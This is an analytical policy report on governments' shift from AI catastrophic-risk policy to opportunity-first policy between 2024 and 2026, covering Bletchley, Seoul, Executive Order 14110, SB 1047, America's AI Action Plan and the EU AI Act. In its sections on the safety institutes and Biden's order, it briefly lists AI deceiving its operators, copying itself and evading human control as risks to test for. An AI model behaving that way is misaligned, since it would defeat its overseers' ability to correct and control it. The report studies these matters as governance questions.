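# The government turn from AI safety to AI opportunity, 2024 to 2026

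## What governments had promised by 2024, and how to tell whether they turned

In 2023 several governments began to treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a possible source of catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of critical systems or a permanent loss of human control. They held summits on the risk, founded public bodies to test for it and, in the United States, ordered companies to report on it. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025 the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and the hosts of the international AI summits began to present AI mainly as an economic and strategic opportunity, a change this report calls the turn. By December 2026 some governments, most clearly the United Kingdom's, were reconsidering parts of it.

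Governments have used some basic terms loosely. AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. Most of the policy is about frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable available at the time.

### Why governments took up catastrophic risk

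OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 caught most governments unprepared. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, called it a "Sputnik moment for humanity" in the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the two most cited computer scientists in the world, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Meta's leaders did not sign.

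Five months later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, read the sentence out at the Royal Society. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) granted that a complete loss of control was among the most unlikely cases, that some experts thought it would never happen, and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be extremely serious if the risk materialised, and because the developers themselves were giving the warning. He said the state had to be involved because companies racing to build the best models should not be "marking their own homework", and because only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

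This argument relies on the size of the possible harm and on who was worried, and very little on evidence that any existing model was dangerous. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, from the same month, acknowledged "significant uncertainty", noted that some experts thought the risks overstated, and concluded that more research was necessary. It is reasonable to guard against a harm that will probably never happen, as people do when they insure their houses against fire. But a policy justified this way is politically fragile, because a minister could drop it by weighing the same uncertainty differently, without having to refute a finding.

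The UK was also pursuing economic gains from AI in 2023. In the same speech, Sunak promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and £2.5 billion for quantum computers, compared with the £100 million already invested in a safety taskforce. He also argued that a reputation for safe AI would attract jobs and investment.

### Bletchley and the first safety institutes

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

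The commitments were much weaker than the account of the risks. The signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop national policies that could differ between countries, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. They encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure dangerous capabilities. No clause obliged a government to pass a law or a company to submit a model for testing. The signatories also recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, so the founding document of the safety period already contained the language of the later turn to opportunity.

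In a separate statement, ten countries and the European Union, this time without China, joined ten AI developers in recognising that governments and companies should work together on testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Four large developers agreed at the summit to open their models for testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given British testers that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

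Those testers worked for the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which Britain created out of its taskforce in the week of the summit. Its stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its job was to run evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves), do basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. The UK government said early evaluations would look for capabilities useful to criminals and weapon-makers, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, weaknesses in a model's safeguards, and abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

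The founding paper used "AI safety" more broadly than most people who worry about catastrophe do, to include psychological, social and economic harms to individuals as well as nations. "AI security", the protection of AI systems against attack, was also in scope from the beginning. But the institute had little power. It was "not a regulator", it took no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and it relied on companies to give it access. The government promised to match the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, provided the need continued.

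The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the American counterpart the same week in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023). The institute would sit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, where it would evaluate advanced models, help develop standards for testing them and give researchers places to test them. It would support duties that President Joe Biden had just assigned to the department by executive order. A year later, the institute had staff and a safety consortium of about 280 members, but no statute specifically established either.

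### What sixteen companies promised at Seoul

At the follow-up summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, responsibility shifted to the developers. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, the Chinese company Zhipu.ai and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. More companies joined later.

In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. There it would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and say what it would do if a model reached or passed them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. As written, this goes further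 than anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

The commitments' weak point is that each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether it has crossed them. A company may revise its approach if it publicly explains why, and it faces no penalty for breaking its word. For that reason, several supporters saw the commitments as a first step. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Bengio said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them, and Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, called them a foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". The law firm Freshfields reported that ministers from 27 nations and the European Union, but not China, also aimed to develop shared thresholds before the French summit.

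The companies published safety frameworks, but these constrained them very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found commitments so vague that an outsider could hardly tell whether a company had kept them. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every best practice already in use among its peers would score 54%.

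### Executive Order 14110

Outside the European Union, which adopted its AI Act in 2024, the firmest legal duty on frontier developers came from *Executive Order 14110* (2023). President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened.

The order's central reporting duty concerns "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), are useful across many contexts, and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks are substantially helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards against such uses still meets the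 definition.

It is hard to know before training whether a model will have these capabilities, so the reporting duty depended on the amount of computation used in training until the Commerce Department defined a better test. The duty covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the elementary arithmetic steps a computer performs. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters also had to report them if the machines could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster at that limit, running at full theoretical speed, would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days.

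Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for the national defence. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing such a model or showed an intent to. Companies had to describe their current and planned training runs and the security around them, and state who held the model weights (the trained parameters) and how the weights were protected. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until NIST wrote guidance for these tests, companies had to report the results of any they had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and the possibility of a model replicating itself.

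The order required companies to give the government information, but not to get its approval before releasing a model. A company could report alarming results and release the model the next day without breaching the reporting duty. Testing was also partly optional in the interim period, since a company that had run no red-team tests had no results to report.

Much of the order dealt with issues such as labour and civil rights rather than catastrophe, and these provisions also mostly called for reports and guidance. Biden asked for reports on AI's effects on jobs and on how federal programmes could help displaced workers. The Labor Department had to write best practices for employers and make clear that those using AI to monitor workers must still pay them for all their hours. The Attorney General had to report on AI in sentencing, bail, parole and predictive policing. Other departments had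 to produce guidance on discrimination in hiring by federal contractors, in tenant screening and in public benefits.

This breadth made the frontier provisions vulnerable, because they shared a document with causes on which the American parties disagree, and a president could revoke that document at any time. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). Within days, he ordered officials to review every action taken under it (Federal Register, 2025).

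### SB 1047 and the veto

California had meanwhile tried to enact a stronger law. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the bill applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, the same computing threshold as in Biden's order. Developers would have had to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), be able to switch off the models they controlled. A new state board would have overseen them. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, reported that the bill included a form of liability for "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and that Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, strongly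 opposed it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that cost and computation are poor measures of danger. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security" while curtailing innovation. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wanted rules to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

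The objection about size is fair, but it supports adding rules for dangerous small models at least as well as it supports having no rules for large ones. The objection about context partly misses the bill's purpose. A system's use in lending decisions or medical records matters a great deal for discrimination and privacy, but it has little bearing on whether the underlying model can help someone build a weapon.

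Newsom's veto was an early but ambiguous sign of the turn, because he accepted much of the safety case. He wrote that "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He said a California-only law might well be warranted if Congress did not act, but that it would need evidence, and he pointed to the US AI Safety Institute and its forthcoming guidance as a source. Less than four months after the veto, Trump revoked the executive order that had given the institute its duties.

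### Five layers of a turn

People who disagree about whether governments turned are often measuring different things. In this report, a turn is a move toward opportunity-first policy, meaning policy whose stated main aim is faster development and adoption of AI, with risk treated as secondary or left to existing law. A government can turn on any of five layers without turning on the others.

Official language is the easiest layer to observe. It consists of the aims and dangers that ministers put first in speeches, titles and summit texts. Binding rules are duties with a legal consequence for breaking them. Institutions are the public bodies that study or test AI, along with their mandates and their access to models. Money means public budgets, where the balance between safety and adoption is more informative than either sum alone. Company practice is what developers do about dangerous capabilities,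 whether by law or by choice. Governments do not control company practice directly, but at Seoul they left the most important decisions to companies. A claim that a government turned is testable only if it names the layer and the starting point.

Britain shows why it is not enough to look at laws or speeches alone. In 2023 Sunak changed the official language a great deal and founded and funded an institute, but he left binding rules unchanged. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", he said in the same speech in which he raised human extinction. When a later government dropped much of that language in 2025, it had no frontier law to repeal, so a count of repealed laws would have shown no change even though the speeches suggested a reversal. The change in language was also uneven. Eight months after ministers took "safety" out of the institute's name, Sir Ken McCallum, head of the domestic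 security service MI5, spoke publicly of future AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control", as the House of Lords Library records.

In the autumn of 2026, the British government again changed its language before it changed the law. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that presented itself as a world leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree on how far rules should go. Within days, the Cabinet Office set out a package of protective measures in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Ministers also proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the clause would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. In November, a parliamentary committee report, *Guardrails for growth*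 (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), still listed the lack of a statutory power to access models among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. In December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, warned that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, as reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026).

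### Events from September 2024 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 September 2024 | Mario Draghi publishes a report on European competitiveness |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 in California |
| 13 January 2025 | The UK publishes its AI Opportunities Action Plan |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110; the Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model |
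| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which starts a review of actions taken under the revoked order |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France hosts the AI Action Summit; the US and the UK decline to sign its declaration |
| 14 February 2025 | The UK renames its institute the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | The US renames its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
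| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes America's AI Action Plan |
| 16 October 2025 | The head of MI5 names loss of control as a potential future risk |
| 19 November 2025 | The European Commission proposes to delay parts of the AI Act |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws |
| February 2026 | India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi |
| June 2026 | A US order creates a category of "covered frontier models", based on cyber capabilities |
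| September 2026 | The US government adopts "Super Intelligence" as its official term for AI |
| 12 October 2026 | The UK Cabinet Office announces measures against growing AI risks |
| October 2026 | UK ministers propose powers to inspect AI companies and test their products |
| 18 November 2026 | The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reports ten gaps in UK safeguards |
| 7 December 2026 | Constantin reports the business secretary's case against a UK-only AI law |

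## Safety rules as barriers to innovation: the United States in 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration made it federal policy to treat AI safety rules as barriers to innovation. The reasoning is that every reporting duty or required test slows developers and raises their costs, so a country with such rules falls behind countries without them, and removing the rules promotes growth. This view also shifts the burden of proof. Biden had required companies to hand over information because a model might be dangerous, whereas an official who sees rules as barriers expects a justification for the delay each rule causes.

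### The revocation and Executive Order 14179

Hours after taking office on 20 January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI. He did so in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), a single order that cancelled 78 of Biden's executive actions. The AI order is the 59th item, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The opening section criticises Biden's policies on diversity, the border and climate, but gives no reason specific to AI.

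Before Trump repealed Biden's order, the Republican platform had called it "dangerous", and Republicans such as Senator Ted Cruz had described its safety standards as "woke", according to the trade publication FedScoop. These complaints, one about slowing the industry and the other about politics, both shaped the policy that followed, though it was unclear at the time of the repeal what that policy would be. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) described the repeal as a "symbolic mark" on the future of AI.

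Trump gave a rationale three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that certain existing policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation", and made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Safety is not among these stated goals, although some safety work could still be done under national security.

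The order required three White House officials, responsible for science, AI and national security, to review every action that agencies had taken under Biden's order and identify any that might obstruct the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and grant all available exemptions in the meantime. Trump did not ask the reviewers to consider whether an action reduced a risk. They could flag a useful safeguard simply because it slowed developers down, though an official could defend it on national security grounds.

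### What lapsed and what survived

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) pointed out that the revocation cancelled Biden's order but not the actions agencies had already taken under it. The effect of the revocation therefore depended on the kind of action.

Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order most affected companies' continuing duties. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that it immediately halted key safety and transparency requirements for developers. The Commerce Department had sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule in September requiring quarterly reports. Both depended on Biden's instruction to collect the information. The revocation did not affect the underlying statute, the Defense Production Act.

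Most of the safety section in Biden's order, published in the Federal Register (2023), consisted of one-off tasks due within 90 to 270 days, and the last of those deadlines passed in July 2024. Revoking the order could not undo work that agencies had already finished. The government also kept the answers that companies had given to the survey.

The US AI Safety Institute survived because its existence did not depend on Biden's order. Bloomberg Government credited the order with prompting the institute's creation, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI* explained that the Commerce Department had set it up under authorities it already had. Trump also did not revoke a separate Biden order on building AI infrastructure until 23 July 2025, according to Counsel Stack.

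### Rules for the government's own use of AI

Executive Order 14179 also gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, 60 days to revise Biden's guidance on how agencies use and buy AI. Much of that guidance survived the revision. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, OMB's director, Russell Vought (2025), told agencies to "cut down on bureaucratic bottlenecks" but kept minimum safeguards for "high-impact AI", which covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety.

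An agency must test such a system before using it. It must also write an impact assessment and have it reviewed by someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system. It must then monitor the system, train the people who operate it and, where appropriate, let anyone it harms appeal to a human. If the agency cannot meet these requirements, it must stop using the system. However, its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Small pilot projects, intelligence agencies and national security systems are exempt.

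Brookings compared the old and new guidance and concluded that OMB had reinforced Biden's structure rather than dismantling it. The new guidance removed some uses from the list of sensitive ones, including election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent, and moved the compliance deadline from December 2024 to April 2026. But it also required agencies to disclose their waivers publicly, and a companion memo barred vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traced both administrations' guidance to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

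The administration kept some of the safeguards it inherited, but they have little to do with catastrophic risk. They protect people from bad government decisions and do not limit the models that a company may build.

### America's AI Action Plan

The White House published its full strategy on 23 July 2025, after receiving over 10,000 public comments. *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and recommends actions to federal agencies under three pillars. The first is faster innovation, through deregulation, research and wider adoption. The second is infrastructure, meaning data centres, chip factories and the power to run them. The third is diplomacy and security, which includes selling American AI to allies and enforcing chip export controls. The plan is not a law and sets no budget for its recommendations.

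The White House wanted to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI, and told the Office of Management and Budget to work with every federal agency to revise or repeal those that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment". It also wanted a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, had begun under Biden, to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". The review would also cover the FTC's final orders and settlements, which the agency might seek to change or set aside.

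The plan also put financial pressure on states. Agencies that hand out discretionary AI funding would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit the funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. The White House said it would not interfere with "prudent laws" that were not unduly restrictive, but it did not define either term. A state would have to guess which laws might cost it funding, which could discourage legislators even if no agency ever withheld a grant.

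Many of the barriers in the second pillar are unrelated to AI safety. The White House proposed to exempt some data centre work from detailed environmental review, speed up permits and open federal land to construction. Slow permits can delay a data centre, but the plan uses the same language of red tape for permits and for Biden's AI order, so evidence that permits cause delays can seem to support repealing safety rules as well.

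### Removing "ideological bias"

The other Republican complaint, about politics, produced two further measures. The White House told NIST, the federal standards agency, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. These deletions would not concern the risks of weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Removing the references to misinformation comes closest to affecting security, since Biden's order had asked companies for test results on the use of AI to influence events.

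Trump signed the second measure on the day the plan came out. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) allows agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. A model must be truthful when users ask for factual information, and it must be neutral, meaning it must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). As evidence of the problem, Trump cited an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers.

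The order applies only to government purchases, and Trump wrote that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" sold privately. New contracts must include the two principles. If a vendor breaks them and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. To ease compliance, Trump told OMB to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its answers. Even so, the order created a new requirement about how models behave while the administration was campaigning against such requirements. The administration was evidently willing to burden AI companies for a purpose it considered important.

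### What the plan kept

The White House kept a good deal of work on severe risks, mostly as a matter of national security. It warned that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June, would lead tests of frontier models for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". The government would recruit leading researchers to do the work. The White House considered American models the most important to monitor because it thought foreign adversaries would probably soon have models with similar dangers.

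In the plan, the White House also acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It proposed a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness against attack. Safety researchers had wanted this work for years. The White House justified it by arguing that the military cannot make full use of a system it cannot predict.

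On biosecurity, the plan called for stricter safety rules than Biden's rather than treating such rules as a barrier. Biden had told agencies that fund life-sciences research to require grant recipients to order synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen for dangerous sequences, and had suggested that a supplier's own attestation could serve as proof. Trump's White House wanted to require screening and customer checks at every institution with federal research funding, backed by enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also proposed a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers.

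The plan also prepares for failures. Federal guides for responding to cyber incidents would cover AI systems, and a new centre would share information about AI threats with the operators of critical infrastructure.

| Subject | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | America's AI Action Plan (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Must report training plans, security measures and red-team results | No duty to report; CAISI tests models in partnership with developers |
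| Large computing clusters | Owners must report their location and total computing power | No duty to report; faster permits and access to federal land |
| Foreign users of American computing | Cloud providers to report foreign customers who train large models | Officials to explore location checks on advanced chips |
| Weapons and cyber risks | Energy Department to build tests; NIST to write guidance | CAISI to lead tests with security agencies |
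| Loss of control | Evading human control is one of the listed dangers; companies report tests for self-replication | Not among the listed risks to test for; research on control and interpretability |
| Synthetic DNA and RNA | Screening as a condition of life-sciences funding, with attestation as one form of proof | Screening and customer checks for all federally funded research institutions, with enforcement |
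| Critical infrastructure | Yearly risk assessments; safety guidelines, then steps to make them mandatory | Information sharing, guidance and incident response |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify | Consultation on risks and benefits | Active encouragement |
| Fake images, audio and video | Standards for labelling and detection | Standards for handling fake evidence in court |
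| Jobs and discrimination | Reports on jobs; guidance against discrimination in hiring and housing | Research on jobs and retraining; no guidance on discrimination |

The main loss was the government's right to information from AI companies. Under the plan, CAISI could learn more than before about a company that cooperated, but very little about one that did not. The government also stopped listing loss of control as a risk to test for, although some of the research it proposed would help with the problem.

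### Supporters and critics

At the plan's launch, Trump said that innovators should be "rewarded with a green light, not strangled with red tape", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan*. Many businesses agreed, as shown by endorsements collected by the American Presidency Project, an online archive. The chip designer Arm welcomed faster data centre construction and the export programme, while the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, praised the permitting reform and workforce measures. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, liked the focus on "removing roadblocks or aiding adoption". These supporters mainly welcomed help with building and selling AI, so their statements are weak evidence that Biden's reporting duty had been holding them back.

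R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* also praised the plan. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, said the plan "puts corporate profits ahead of public safety". The Washington Examiner quoted the remark from a statement announcing the group's rival "People's AI Action Plan". Specialists had already disagreed about the January revocation of Biden's AI order. In *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, some expected companies to feel free to resist safety efforts, while others pointed out that much of Biden's order resembled the AI orders of Trump's first term.

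### Testing the barrier argument

The barrier argument justifies revoking Executive Order 14110 only if four claims are true: the rules were burdensome, the burden slowed development, slower development harms the country, and existing law already covers the harms the rules addressed. The White House never set out the argument this way, but its case depends on something like it. The argument is weak against what Biden's order required of AI developers, but stronger as a warning about the rules that might have followed.

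In its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department estimated that the reporting duty would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees. It thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, all of them well-resourced. Divided among 15 companies, the work comes to about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's time. A department has reason to underestimate the burden of its own rule, and this figure may leave out costs such as legal advice. But even ten times as much work would be a small expense for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

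The best-founded complaint was about using computing power to trigger the reporting duty. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), as Newsom had, that computing power is a poor measure of risk. It also warned that the duty could weigh most on open-source projects, where it is often unclear who owns or possesses a model. But it proposed basing the reports on a model's performance instead, which supports redesigning the duty rather than abolishing it.

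The White House's stronger point was that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The order's text partly supports this. Biden told officials to write AI safety guidelines for critical infrastructure and take steps to make them mandatory. He also asked for recommendations on regulating models that could help people build weapons, including their training and publication. A company could reasonably have expected more rules, but Trump could have dropped those plans and kept the reports.

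It is even harder to show that the order slowed development. In his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Trump called it an "attempt to paralyze this industry" (White House, 2025). Yet no company had needed permission to train or release a model, and the Commerce Department noted in 2024 that the threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". In July 2025 the White House described the United States as the world leader in models, computing hardware and data centre construction. The country could hardly have built that lead in the six months after the order was revoked. Development might have been faster still without the order, but "paralyze" is not a fair description of its effect.

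The White House also blamed slow adoption, more than a shortage of models, for holding back AI's benefits. The causes it listed included complex regulation, but also distrust of the technology and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". If that is right, some safety work speeds up adoption, because a hospital, for example, is more likely to buy a properly tested system. The plan also quotes Vice President JD Vance's argument that onerous regulation unfairly benefits established companies. That is often true of rules that small firms struggle to afford, but Biden's reporting requirement had the opposite effect, because it applied almost entirely to the largest developers.

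The harm from slower development depends on the length of the delay and what is gained in return. Falling a year behind a rival could matter a great deal, but the reports would take only a few hundred hours of staff time, too little to matter much, and would show the government what the most capable models could do. The Commerce Department had also defended the reports on grounds of national strength, arguing that the military would need these models to stay competitive and that officials could not judge which were reliable or secure enough without information from the developers.

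Existing law covers many harms from AI, including fraud and unlawful discrimination, but it mostly applies after someone has been hurt, and lawsuits would do little to remedy a harm such as a pandemic. Biden's reporting duty was meant to warn the government beforehand, but the plan replaced it with voluntary cooperation. The White House also accepted that older laws can leave gaps. It praised a new law against sexually explicit deepfakes and said that further action was needed on fake evidence in court. Its review of FTC cases could also weaken enforcement of the existing law that this part of the argument relies on.

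## Competitiveness and simplification: the European Union after the Draghi report

The European Union kept its main AI law, the AI Act of 2024, in force, but in 2026 lawmakers postponed a large part of it and softened some of its duties. Their stated aim was competitiveness, meaning the ability of European companies to keep up with American and Chinese ones. European officials paired this aim with "simplification", which can mean reducing paperwork while keeping the same protections, or reducing the protections themselves.

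### What Draghi argued

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, wrote *The future of European competitiveness* (2024) for the European Commission, the EU's executive, at the request of its president, Ursula von der Leyen. Draghi's main concern was slow growth. At constant prices, the gap between American and European output widened from slightly more than 15% in 2002 to 30% in 2023, though it was 12% after adjusting for purchasing power. European labour productivity rose to 95% of the American level by 1995, then fell below 80%. Draghi attributed most of this decline to digital technology. Excluding the tech sector, European productivity would have grown about as fast as American productivity over the previous twenty years.

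Draghi's main remedy was for the EU to invest about an extra 5% of its GDP every year, several times the 1–2% that the Marshall Plan gave to the countries it helped after the Second World War. *Draghi Report makes wide ranging recommendations to boost European competitiveness*, by the law firm HSF Kramer, put the sum at €750–800 billion a year.

Draghi also wanted to cut the regulatory burden. More than 60% of EU companies saw regulation as an obstacle to investment, and 55% of small and medium-sized ones named regulatory obstacles and administration as their greatest challenge. He counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and over 270 regulators active in digital networks. He wrote that many of these laws dictate business practices to avert risks that may only appear later. His example was the AI Act, which puts extra requirements on general-purpose models above a certain amount of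 computing power, "a threshold which some state-of-the-art models already exceed". Draghi concluded that only larger companies, often from outside the EU, could afford to comply with all the rules, and that some young companies might avoid Europe altogether.

Draghi's complaint about the threshold is odd, because lawmakers set it to catch the most capable models. Catching many ordinary models too would be a fault, but he did not argue that it did. His objection to the Act's overlap with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, was more practical. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* quotes his recommendation to remove the overlaps and simplify the GDPR.

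### The AI Act's tiers and timetable

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, describes four levels of risk, which depend mostly on what a system is for. The EU bans uses at the highest level, of which there were originally eight, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk uses are legal but carry heavy duties, such as managing risks and reporting incidents. They include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or credit applicants, or assists in surgery. Limited-risk systems mainly have to be open about what they are, so a chatbot must tell people they are talking to a machine. Most AI systems fall into the lowest level, where the Act adds no such duties.

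The part of the Act most relevant to catastrophic risk is a separate set of rules for general-purpose models, which apply whatever people use the models for. All developers of these models must document them, and developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must do much more. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

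The AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to take effect in stages over the next three years. The bans began in February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were due in August 2026, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices were due a year later.

### From "no pause" to a proposed delay

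The Commission began in February 2025 by announcing that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The announcement came in the same week that the US vice president criticised European rules in Paris. The directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped people sue over harm from AI by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. A new product liability law still lets people claim compensation when defective software injures them or damages their property, but it does much less for someone whom a hiring tool has unfairly rejected.

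In April 2025 the Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan. Most of it concerned computing infrastructure, data and adoption, but Freshfields' *AI Continent Action Plan calls for simplification of EU data rules* highlighted a promise to make the AI Act "workable" through templates and guidelines. At this stage the Commission was offering companies help with the rules but did not plan to change them.

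Companies and some governments wanted the Commission to go further. In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for the AI Act to be paused. In July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the rules for both general-purpose AI models and high-risk systems. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that there would be no pause.

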